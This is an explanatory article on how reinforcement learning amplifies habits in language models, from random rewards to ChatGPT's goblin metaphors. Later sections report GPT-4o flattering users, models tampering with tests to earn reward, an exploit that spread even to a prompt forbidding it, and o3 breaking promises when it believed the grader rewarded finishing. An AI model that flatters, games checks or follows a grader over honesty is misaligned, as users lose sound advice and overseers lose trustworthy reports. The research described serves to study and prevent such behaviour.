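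The result for the smaller Qwen model suggests that contamination isn't enough to produce a large gain. The Llama result isn't evidence that gains occur without contamination, because Chen and colleagues report signs of contamination in both the original Llama model and its teacher model.

### Random rewards as a probe

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used synthetic arithmetic word problems to avoid testing on memorised questions. They tested checkpoints (saved copies) of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model from different stages of its original training. The table shows the average gain from reinforcement learning at three of these checkpoints.

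| Checkpoint | Gain with correct rewards (points) | Gain with random rewards (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Early in pretraining | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of pretraining | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Soon after training moved to more specialised data | large | 26.8 |

Accuracy at the third checkpoint started at 13.5%, and four of the eight runs with random rewards raised it to between 59% and 77.5%. Memorised test answers are unlikely to explain these gains, since the problems were synthetic.

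In another experiment, the second and third checkpoints trained on the same saved responses with the same random rewards. Over 16 runs, the third gained 13.7 points on average and the second gained 2.9. With a different set of saved responses, the third gained 4.5 points and the second gained 0.6. Response quality can't explain the gap between the checkpoints, because both used the same responses. The experiment doesn't rule out clipping, whose effect depends on the probability each checkpoint assigns to each token.

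Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in every run. They conclude that gains depend on what the starting model can already do and on whether the prompt brings out that ability.

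The best run is a poor measure of a systematic effect because its score also rises when results vary more. The average effect of random rewards was unstable too, ranging from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8 across 12 checkpoints from the later stage. The gain exceeded 10 points at only three of these checkpoints.

Random drift could produce some of the positive averages. A model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain 86.5. If it can already solve many problems but often fails to use the right method or format, a few lucky runs can raise the average even if training doesn't consistently push scores up.

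The effect of random rewards may also depend on the training prompts. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) report that random rewards can improve performance when training covers a narrow set of prompts, but raise entropy and damage abilities when it covers a broad one. Their narrow sets contained 100 mathematics prompts and their broad sets contained 10,000 mixed prompts, so the number of prompts could also have contributed to the difference.

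Likely responses earn random rewards more often, and this has been proposed as the reason they benefit. They also receive more random penalties, so it can't be the whole explanation.

These experiments suggest that model families respond differently mainly because their starting models differ. Clipping can strengthen a model's existing habits, and drift can do so by chance, but the result only looks like an improvement if those habits help on the test. Contamination probably adds to the gains on MATH-500, but it can't explain those on synthetic problems. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* therefore recommends including random or otherwise uninformative rewards as a control when testing a new training method.

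### When rewards do contain information

Rewarding a particular habit changes a model's behaviour much faster than rewarding responses at random. When Shao and colleagues rewarded every response that contained the word "python", Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in more than 99% of its solutions after 20 steps.

Mistakes in an automatic check can have the same effect. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, finds that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors a model can learn to trigger may stop progress or ruin performance.

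Most training with verifiable rewards targets correct answers rather than particular habits, so a habit gains a reward gap if it makes correct answers more likely. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) studied this by pretraining small models from scratch on known data. Three of the datasets contained solutions in recognisable formats. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 each used a different style of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 used ordinary language. After pretraining, the researchers trained the models on grade-school mathematics problems with verifiable rewards.

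In a model with 150 million parameters, the TinyGSM format displaced the others in almost every solution before the end of the first pass through the training problems. Accuracy rose most at the same time. By the end of training, however, the model's pass@64 had fallen slightly.

In most runs, the format with the highest accuracy after pretraining became dominant. Sometimes the dominant format was not the most common one at the start. One model initially used the OpenMathInstruct1 format for 62% of its solutions and TinyGSM for 28%, but TinyGSM became dominant during the first pass.

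The equations for separate logits show how a reward gap can overcome a head start. Suppose the two formats begin with those shares, a third format has the remaining 10%, and their success rates are as follows:

| Success rates (62%, 28% and 10% formats) | Rate of change of the 62% format's logit | Rate of change of the 28% format's logit |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, 40%, 5% | −0.002 | 0.027 |
| 30%, 32%, 5% | 0.012 | 0.011 |

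With a gap of 10 percentage points, the better format starts becoming more common immediately, but with a gap of 2 points, the popularity effect is stronger at first, so the format that is already more common becomes even more so.

Larger models, with 1 billion parameters, usually settled on ordinary language instead, even though one of them had rarely used it at the start. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at reaching correct answers without code. The same pretraining data can therefore lead to different output formats, depending on which works best for the model.

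With a stronger KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.01 instead of 0.001), TinyGSM-style solutions still dominated, but the model kept writing some solutions in ordinary language. Single-attempt accuracy was about the same, and pass@64 no longer fell.

In one case, training amplified the less accurate format. Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pretraining data. The model began with similar shares of each format as before, and its TinyGSM solutions were still more accurate, but training made it use the OpenMathInstruct1 format almost exclusively. It ended up less accurate than the model that had settled on TinyGSM, and its accuracy fell further near the end of training.

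The popularity effect could have started this takeover if the difference in accuracy was small. Practice could then have made it last, because a model that mostly uses one format gets more training in it. If the common format improves enough, it earns more reward on average than the other format. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Repeating the run with equal starting shares would show whether the worse format needed its larger starting share to take over.

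## Why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins

From late 2025, ChatGPT mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in its metaphors. One answer, quoted in Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026), included the phrase "because ovens are filthy little goblins". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on 29 April, attributes the habit to the company unknowingly rewarding creature metaphors while training the model to sound playful.

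### Where the goblins appeared

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in a check for verbal tics. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

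A rise of 175% means 2.75 times as many mentions, but OpenAI doesn't give the absolute rate. If 1 response in 10,000 mentioned a goblin before the launch, fewer than 3 in 10,000 did afterwards.

A small outside test suggests that the word "goblin" was rare in ordinary chat. *goblin mode 24 hours later* describes asking five GPT models, ten times each, what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned goblins once, and the three later models never did. The post treats this as evidence against a training artefact, but ten responses per model are too few to show that. If a model mentioned goblins in 1% of its responses, ten responses would contain none about 90% of the time.

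With GPT-5.4, OpenAI and its users noticed a bigger increase. This time the company found that creature words were especially common in conversations with users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. A system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, set this personality. It asked for an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" who undercuts pretension through playful language.

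Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses shows how the two groups compare with the ChatGPT average:

| | Share of mentions | Share of responses | Mentions per response, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | 66.7% | 2.5% | 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7 |
| Everything else | 33.3% | 97.5% | 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.342 |

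Since 26.7 / 0.342 is about 78, mentions were roughly 78 times as frequent per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

OpenAI argues that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. That is reasonable, but the concentration alone doesn't show that training caused the habit. The Nerdy prompt encourages this kind of language, and people who choose a personality with that name may talk about fantasy games more than other users.

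### The reward for creature words

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding tool, to compare the rewards for responses that the model had written during reinforcement learning. For the same tasks, some responses contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and others didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for the responses with those words.

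The 76.2% is the share of datasets, not responses, in which creature words raised the score. A dataset counts whether the increase was large or small, so the figure doesn't measure the size of the reward gap. Its strength as evidence also depends on the number of datasets, which OpenAI doesn't give. If there were 21, for example, creature words would have raised the score in 16 of them. Tossing 21 coins gives at least 16 heads only 1.3% of the time.

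The audit also doesn't show whether the words themselves earned the extra reward. A response with a goblin metaphor is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing only the metaphor with a plain phrase and scoring both versions.

Early in training, it hardly matters whether the reward favours the word "goblin" itself or only playfulness, because REINFORCE strengthens every token of a high-scoring response, including an incidental "goblin". The difference matters more later. If the reward depends only on playfulness, equally playful responses without goblins score just as well, and the push towards goblins fades as the model samples more of those responses. If the word itself raises the score, responses that contain it still score higher than equally playful ones that don't.

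### Two feedback loops

OpenAI describes a single loop with five steps. Training rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded responses contain a verbal tic, and the tic becomes more common in rollouts. Some of those rollouts are then used for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model even more likely to produce the tic. These steps combine two loops that work differently.

One feedback loop occurs within reinforcement learning. Responses that mention goblins receive slightly higher rewards on average, so updates tend to make goblins more common in the next batch. This loop continues only while the reward is in use.

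The other loop runs across training stages. Developers save a model's responses and use them as examples when they fine-tune a later model. The later model imitates whatever the examples contain, so it can pick up a habit without receiving the reward that created it.

The loop within reinforcement learning resembles the amplification produced by the REINFORCE update. OpenAI's best evidence for this loop is that creature words became more common under the Nerdy prompt during training. The prompt alone can't explain that increase, though it may have made creature words common enough at the start for the reward to reinforce them.

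Still, policy-gradient amplification is an inferred explanation. OpenAI doesn't name its algorithm, so outsiders don't know whether it used a KL penalty or divided rewards by their standard deviation, which can give a tiny reward gap the effect of a large one. Without knowing the size of the gap and how often the model mentioned goblins at the start, nobody can calculate how fast the habit should have grown, and a habit that starts out rare can grow extremely slowly. OpenAI also doesn't report a training run that left out only the Nerdy reward, which would show how much of the increase came from that reward and how much from other rewards or older training data.

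### What a model inherits from copied responses

In theory, supervised fine-tuning on a model's own responses copies a habit without strengthening it. The training maximises the average log-probability of the examples, which is highest when the model gives each response a probability equal to its frequency in the data. If 1% of the examples mention goblins, a model that matches the data perfectly mentions goblins 1% of the time.

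*Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (Sheng, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that copying can transfer much of what a model learns through reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model for 1,000 steps with MaxRL, a relative of REINFORCE that gives extra weight to prompts the model rarely solves, and saved every response. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the starting model on the saved responses in their original order, including the wrong ones, without using any rewards. On four tests, the copy's accuracy stayed within an average of 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points of the original run's.

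On a set of logic puzzles, the untrained model scored 71.9 points below the model trained with rewards. Fine-tuning it repeatedly on only the last batch of responses reduced the gap to 0.9 points. The saved responses also improved a different, smaller model.

When Sheng and colleagues presented the batches in reverse order, the model's accuracy on a mathematics test rose from about 57% to 70%, then fell back to about 57% as it reached the earliest responses. The copied skill lasted only until the model had trained on enough examples without it. These experiments measured mathematics and puzzles, not style, but imitation works on the whole text of a response, so there is no obvious reason why it would copy a puzzle-solving method and leave out a favourite word.

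Copying strengthens a habit only if something favours the examples that contain it. Suppose developers keep only the best responses for training, and responses with goblins are twice as likely to be selected. This selection has the same effect as a reward: the odds of a goblin double with each generation of models, so a rate of 1% grows to 24% after five generations.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether habits grow over repeated rounds of copying. The researchers gave small models one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism or flattery. In each round, they used supervised fine-tuning to train a fresh copy of the initial model on the previous model's responses. The traits mostly stayed the same or faded. When the models wrote free-form documents instead of chat responses, a trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 trials.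 In the chat experiments, the rare cases of growth usually disappeared when the researchers reran the experiments with new random seeds.

The result was different with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training that uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Roe and colleagues treated the newest model's response as the preferred one and, in their main set-up, the initial model's as the worse one. When each round started from the previous round's model, traits reliably grew over a wide range of settings, and responses often remained coherent. Restarting from the initial model each round mostly prevented the growth.

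This supports the idea that growth needs a continuing push in one direction, which the preference pairs were designed to supply. OpenAI warns that later training can reinforce a tic if developers reuse the responses as fine-tuning examples or preference data. Roe and colleagues' results suggest that preference data carries the greater risk, although their experiments used small datasets and only 12 test questions for each trait.

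### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking began mentioning goblins and gremlins less often. This removed the prompt that led to most of the mentions, but it didn't change what the model had learned. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. When the company searched the model's supervised fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", so GPT-5.5 could learn the habit by imitation, even without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

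Copying alone would keep the rate of goblin mentions steady, so it doesn't easily explain an increase over GPT-5.4. Some of the examples may have come from the Nerdy personality but appeared in the training data without its prompt. If such examples made up 10% of the data and mentioned goblins 78 times as often as the rest, the average rate in the data would be 0.9 + 0.1 × 78 = 8.7 times the rate in the rest. Selecting high-scoring responses or doing further reinforcement learning with the same reward could also have raised the rate. OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5's own reinforcement learning included the Nerdy reward.

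OpenAI has since removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered training data that contained them. Because these changes came too late for GPT-5.5, OpenAI also added an instruction to Codex. According to Mother Jones, the model must "never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. *Wired* reported the instruction the day before OpenAI published its explanation. The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction.

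Filtering should help later models more because it removes the examples they would imitate. It may not catch everything, since Roe and colleagues cite earlier work in which one model passed beliefs to another through data with no mention of them. OpenAI's report gives no figures for a model trained after the changes. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence up to 1 October and found few comparable measurements for the newest models from any developer.

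### How the habit spread beyond its prompt

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins also rose without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to other conversations.

Shared parameters would produce this pattern. If an update adds the same amount c to the log-odds of mentioning a goblin with and without the Nerdy prompt, it multiplies the odds by eᶜ in both cases. For a rare word, this is almost the same as multiplying its probability by eᶜ. A fourfold increase might take the rate from 2% to 8% under Nerdy and from 0.026% to about 0.1% elsewhere. Both rates grow by the same factor, so Nerdy responses still mention goblins 78 times as often as other responses.

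In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied what determines how far a habit spreads. They generated responses to thousands of ordinary questions, kept only those that mentioned a goblin, and fine-tuned small models on them, each under one of 15 system prompts. They did the same for three other behaviours: flattery, short reasoning and cheating on programming tests. Using two base models, they produced 120 fine-tuned models. The models learned by imitation, without reward, so the experiment tests how far a habit spreads but not how reward amplifies it.

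The habit spread more widely from some training prompts than from others. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of responses under that prompt and 39.4% under others. When the training prompt was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit was mostly confined to that prompt, where the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than under others.

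Zhao and colleagues subtract one rate from the other, while OpenAI compares relative increases, which may be why their findings look opposite. In the example with a fourfold increase, subtraction gives a difference of almost 8 points, so the habit would count as having barely spread.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the variation to a default persona, the helpful assistant that a model plays when it has no special instructions. They propose that this persona influences the model's behaviour under every prompt. Training under a prompt that evokes something close to the default would then change behaviour everywhere, while training under an unusual role would mainly change behaviour in that role. To test this, they measured how much each prompt changed the model's internal activations compared with the default. The habit spread less when it was trained under prompts that caused larger changes,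 with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

They also made the playful prompt more like the default by training the model to give its default responses under that prompt. The difference between prompts then fell from 18.5 points to −0.1 for cheating, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins. Closeness to the default persona therefore explains much less about the spread of goblins than about the spread of cheating.

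Earlier training had a much larger effect. Models that learned to mention goblins under a special prompt did so in 63.8% of responses under that prompt and 0.4% under other prompts, averaged over three training prompts. When models had first learned the habit without a system prompt, these rates were 72.8% and 68.0%. The first round alone had produced a rate of 46.4%, so the second added more than 21 points under prompts it never used, compared with almost nothing when there was no first round.

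This may be closer to ChatGPT's situation. If the model already tended to mention goblins sometimes in ordinary conversation, Nerdy training could have strengthened that general tendency instead of creating a separate one. OpenAI found more mentions of goblins across ChatGPT after GPT-5.1, and it says the habit may have started earlier.

Zhao and colleagues also tested what they call persona-preserving regularisation, a way to contain a habit. While the model learns under one prompt, a KL penalty keeps its responses under the default prompt close to those it gave before training. The table shows how often models mentioned goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" after training.

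| Model | Penalty | Under the training prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | none | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | yes | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | yes | 64.0% | 6.1% |

The penalty applied only to the default prompt, but it reduced goblins under many prompts that it never covered.

### A rewarded exploit that spread

In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems whose automatic check had a flaw. The model could define its own test function, and any test function that ran without an error earned the same full reward as a correct solution. The training prompt always described the model as an expert Python programmer. The next table shows how often the model exploited the flaw while giving a wrong solution.

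| Prompt during testing | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with persona penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert programmer (used in training) | 0% | 49.8% | 0.2% |
| No system prompt | 0% | 41.8% | 0% |
| Helpful assistant | 0% | 54.7% | 0% |
| Instruction not to exploit the check | 0% | 53.6% | 0% |

In this case, both the reward and the behaviour before training are known. An exploit that was absent from the initial tests appeared in about half of all responses within 200 updates. It also spread to prompts that were not used in training, including one that forbade it.

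The persona penalty kept most of the gain in accuracy. Under the training prompt, the model solved 38.0% of problems before training, 45.4% after ordinary GRPO and 44.2% after GRPO with the penalty. An ordinary KL penalty, which acts on responses under the training prompt, also stopped the exploit but left accuracy at 40.7%. Accuracy varied by several points between runs, so the two penalties' ranking on accuracy is less certain than their effect on the exploit.

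The post *RL creates split personas* argues that reinforcement learning tends to make a model behave differently in different contexts, because the model learns whatever earns reward in each one, but it calls this far from proven. It could be true when training covers many contexts with different rewards. But in the programming experiment, nothing penalised the exploit under the other prompts, and OpenAI doesn't mention any reward that discouraged goblins outside Nerdy.

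In the goblin experiment, the persona penalty left the habit intact under the training prompt, but in the programming experiment it removed the exploit even under the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because fine-tuning examples keep demonstrating a habit, while reinforcement learning can only reward what the model samples. The penalty may have made the exploit so rare that there was almost nothing for the reward to reinforce. The penalty might be less effective against a habit that the training prompt already encourages, as the Nerdy prompt probably did with goblins.

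## Flattery, cheating on tests and narrowing recommendations

OpenAI's account of the goblins leaves out how common the habit was at first and how much reward it earned. In other cases, researchers have known at least one of these, because they added a bonus of known size to the reward or counted how often a model cheated at each step of training. These cases help to show whether an unwanted behaviour became dominant because it earned more reward than any alternative, or because it started out common, benefited from chance or appeared often in the training data.

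### A reward that favours the wrong behaviour

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a system that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing it. The system found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

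The boat could earn more points by circling than by completing the course normally. Any method that maximised the score well enough would therefore have chosen circling, including one that compared strategies without sampling from a policy. Compounding updates could affect how soon the boat began to circle, but they did not make circling the best strategy. OpenAI gives no training curve, so it is unknown how quickly the boat's behaviour changed.

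The targets gave a shaping reward, which is a reward for steps towards a goal. DeepMind (2020) notes that such rewards can change the best policy unless they are "potential-based", meaning they are given for the change in some measure of progress, such as distance along the course. A boat that circles back to its starting point has made no progress, so it would get no potential-based reward overall.

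A feedback loop is a more useful explanation when the same reward can lead to different results. The best test is therefore to keep the reward fixed and see whether the results change with different starting frequencies, training order or data.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

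OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the update introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

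A modest change in how rewards are weighted can reverse the direction of training. Suppose flattery lowers the main reward by 0.1 and raises the user-feedback reward by 0.3. If user feedback has a weight of 20%, flattery changes the total reward by 0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 0.3 = −0.02, so training removes it. At a weight of 30%, the change is 0.7 × (−0.1) + 0.3 × 0.3 = +0.02, so training makes flattery more common.

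If something like this happened, GPT-4o resembles the boat race, because the combined reward favoured the unwanted behaviour. A loop within training could still have turned a slight preference for flattery into a strong habit. This loop is an inference. OpenAI's description of its reinforcement learning broadly matches REINFORCE, but the company doesn't say how common flattery was before the update or how fast it grew, and it reports no training run without the new signal.

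Users could create another feedback loop, since they approve of flattering responses and their ratings then train the next version. The version described here was in use for less than a week, so users' ratings of it had little time to influence anything.

OpenAI's standard evaluations gave good results before the release, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured flattery. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data the new reward used, so a model that had learned to get approval would do well in them. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

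The company has since promised to measure flattery before each release and to block a release over personality problems even when its metrics look good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which would change the reward itself. The other changes only make it more likely that someone notices the flattery in time.

### Biases of a known size

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a controlled version of this problem. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using another language model to score its responses. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise or a phrase wishing the reader well. They recorded the original score separately, so they could see when the model began to earn the bonus without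 improving its answers.

The table gives the step at which this became visible in six runs. An odds ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in poor responses than in good ones during the first 60 steps.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Task | Step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good wishes | Health questions | 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | Health questions | 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | Following instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
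| A set format | Following instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Health questions | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Following instructions | 478 | 0.53 |

The bonus was the same in every run, but the time it took to have an effect varied sevenfold. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how closely each feature correlated with good answers. This is plausible, because if self-praise usually appears in weak responses, their lower original score cancels part of the bonus and leaves a smaller reward gap. With only six runs, though, the starting frequency of each feature could account for some of the pattern.

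The bonus had no visible effect in two further runs, one rewarding good wishes in the instruction task and the other a set format in the health task. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model produced these features too rarely to learn from them, as the popularity effect would predict. They didn't test this by making the features more common at the start.

Once the model had begun to exploit a bonus, the frequency of the rewarded feature usually rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The set format was the exception, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. Wang and colleagues point out that the format was hard to produce, since the model managed it only 66% of the time even when asked to. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may also have contributed, because it removes much of the effect of a bonus's size.

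### From a few bad examples to widespread cheating

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) did change the starting frequency. Its models had to combine a set of numbers to reach a target, and earned a reward if an automatic test passed. They could edit the files that contained the problem and the test, so they could pass without solving the problem. The researchers checked every answer separately but did not use that result in the reward.

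Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning. Two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the task. The researchers then fine-tuned those six before reinforcement learning, using about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept only solutions that passed the test, but 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating.

The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning. Two of them, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, cheated in 80% to 90% of their responses at the peak. A Llama model of similar size never began cheating regularly, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

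When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples and repeated the same reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter model, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the problems honestly. Both runs used the same reward, so the reward can't explain the difference. A few cheating examples had made the shortcut common enough for training to amplify it.

The reward still favoured cheating in the clean run. Honest attempts passed 78% of the time, while a competent cheat passes nearly every time, a gap of about 0.22. In the two-action equation, a behaviour that starts ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to reach 50%, so a much longer run might have ended in cheating too.

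Changing the share of bad examples had a similar effect. With 2,000 examples, three smaller models began to cheat sooner when 10% or 20% of the examples showed cheating than when 5% did. One model ended up cheating about 80% of the time in all three conditions, as the equation suggests. The other two levelled off at lower rates when they had seen fewer bad examples, so the starting frequency affected the final rate of cheating as well as the timing, at least within the length of these runs.

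The examples also determined which shortcut became dominant. After fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model cheated almost entirely by tampering with the test. A 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat without any examples always changed the problem instead. Both shortcuts earned full reward, but each model settled on one, much as a policy can settle on one of two equally correct answers.

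Lowering the reward for cheating kept the cheating rate below 20%, and larger penalties worked better. With a penalty of 0.25, a successful cheat still earns 0.75, so honest attempts earn more on average only if they succeed more than 75% of the time. With a penalty of 0.75, they earn more if they succeed more than 25% of the time.

### How soon cheating takes over

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) argues that this kind of cheating depends on the dynamics of training as well as on how well the reward is specified. The largest set of training curves supports that view. Developers therefore may not be able to predict cheating just by testing how often a model cheats before training.

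In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 runs in which small language models learned to solve programming problems with GRPO. Exploiting a flaw in the automatic check earned a model the same reward as a correct solution. *SimHack* defines the onset of cheating as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses cheated. Some models that cheated more often before training reached this point later than models that had cheated less.

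The two-action equation allows for this because the speed of the change also depends on the reward gap. Suppose one model initially cheats 2% of the time and solves most problems honestly, so cheating has a reward gap of only 0.2. Its cheating rate reaches 50% at time 142. Another model initially cheats 1% of the time but rarely succeeds honestly, so the gap is 0.8. Its cheating rate reaches 50% at time 68.

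Sampling more responses per problem could also make cheating start earlier. Deng and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to contain a rare cheat for training to reinforce. If a model cheats once in 1,000 responses, a cheat appears in 1.6% of groups of 16 and in 6.2% of groups of 64. Without GRPO's division, a larger group would hardly change the average update, because each response would count for less. But when every other response fails, the division gives a lone cheat an advantage of 3.9 in a group of 16 and 7.9 in a group of 64, so the average push towards cheating roughly doubles.

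Even with the same model and settings, the onset varied so much by chance that the median of five real runs differed from the median of five others by 24% on average. A simulator was more accurate, with an error of 11%, although Deng and colleagues had fitted it to only ten runs of a smaller model.

The simulator is a simple feedback loop. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct response, a cheat and anything else. It draws a group of responses, compares their rewards as GRPO does, adjusts the probabilities and draws again. An update on one problem can also change the probabilities for others. This small model predicts real runs, which is good evidence for the loop, but its parameters come from training data and could include the effects of other mechanisms.

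Deng and colleagues then used it to choose the order of the training problems. In real runs, four orders chosen this way delayed the onset of cheating by 97% on average compared with four ordinary orders, using the same problems and reward. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, made cheating take over sooner than many other orders did. This may be because the hard problems then come together late in training, when few honest solutions compete with the cheats.

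### Following the grader

A model that tampers with tests may have learned only that trick, or a broader tendency to work out what earns a reward and do it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the broader tendency, which they call reward-seeking, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The team, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, studied saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

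They fine-tuned two copies of each model on invented articles and papers. One set of documents described a grader, the automatic process that scores responses, as rewarding a certain feature while OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The other set reversed the two. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference in behaviour:

grader gap = rate of the feature when the grader favours it − rate of the feature when the grader opposes it

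Many of the features were coding style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. These are harmless and unrelated to cheating, so a model gains from them only by following what it has read about the grader.

The gap, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew as o3's training proceeded. It changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. The later copies had therefore become more responsive to the grader, not just to instructions or documents in general.

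Another test forced the model to choose between finishing a task and keeping a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Copy of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late copy was the more honest of the two when, according to the documents, honesty was advantageous. Counting broken promises under that condition would have made it look like the safer model.

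Comparing a model's behaviour under two beliefs about the grader distinguishes reward-seeking from any single shortcut. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives the example of a model that always skips difficult tests. It would cheat whatever it had read about the grader, so its gap on that behaviour would be zero. A reward-seeking model, by contrast, may never cheat if it expects the grader to notice.

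To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to defer to the user, one to defer to the grader and one to defer to OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each model's largest gap favoured the party it had been trained to defer to. A model that other researchers had trained to cheat had a grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

The growth during o3's training is well supported for coding style, although its strength varied between tests. For honesty, the evidence comes from two copies of the model and two tests. Højmark and colleagues expect the growth to continue because following the grader earns rewards in many environments, while a particular trick works only in some. In a network with shared parameters, small gains from many environments could add up. But they didn't vary the rewards during o3's training, so this feedback loop remains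 an inference from the trend.

### Recommendations that learn from their own past

YouTube has used REINFORCE to choose among millions of videos. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that received rewards for activity such as clicks and watch time, and nothing when a user ignored a recommendation. It learned from records of user behaviour, which covered only videos that earlier versions of the model or other recommenders had shown.

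Without a correction, the model inherits their choices. Write β(a) for the share of the records that show video a, and r(a) for its average reward. With a baseline of zero, training settles where

π(a) is proportional to β(a) r(a)

If two videos are equally good but one appears ten times as often in the records, the model recommends that one ten times as often. The same effect keeps a language model close to a fixed dataset when the baseline is low.

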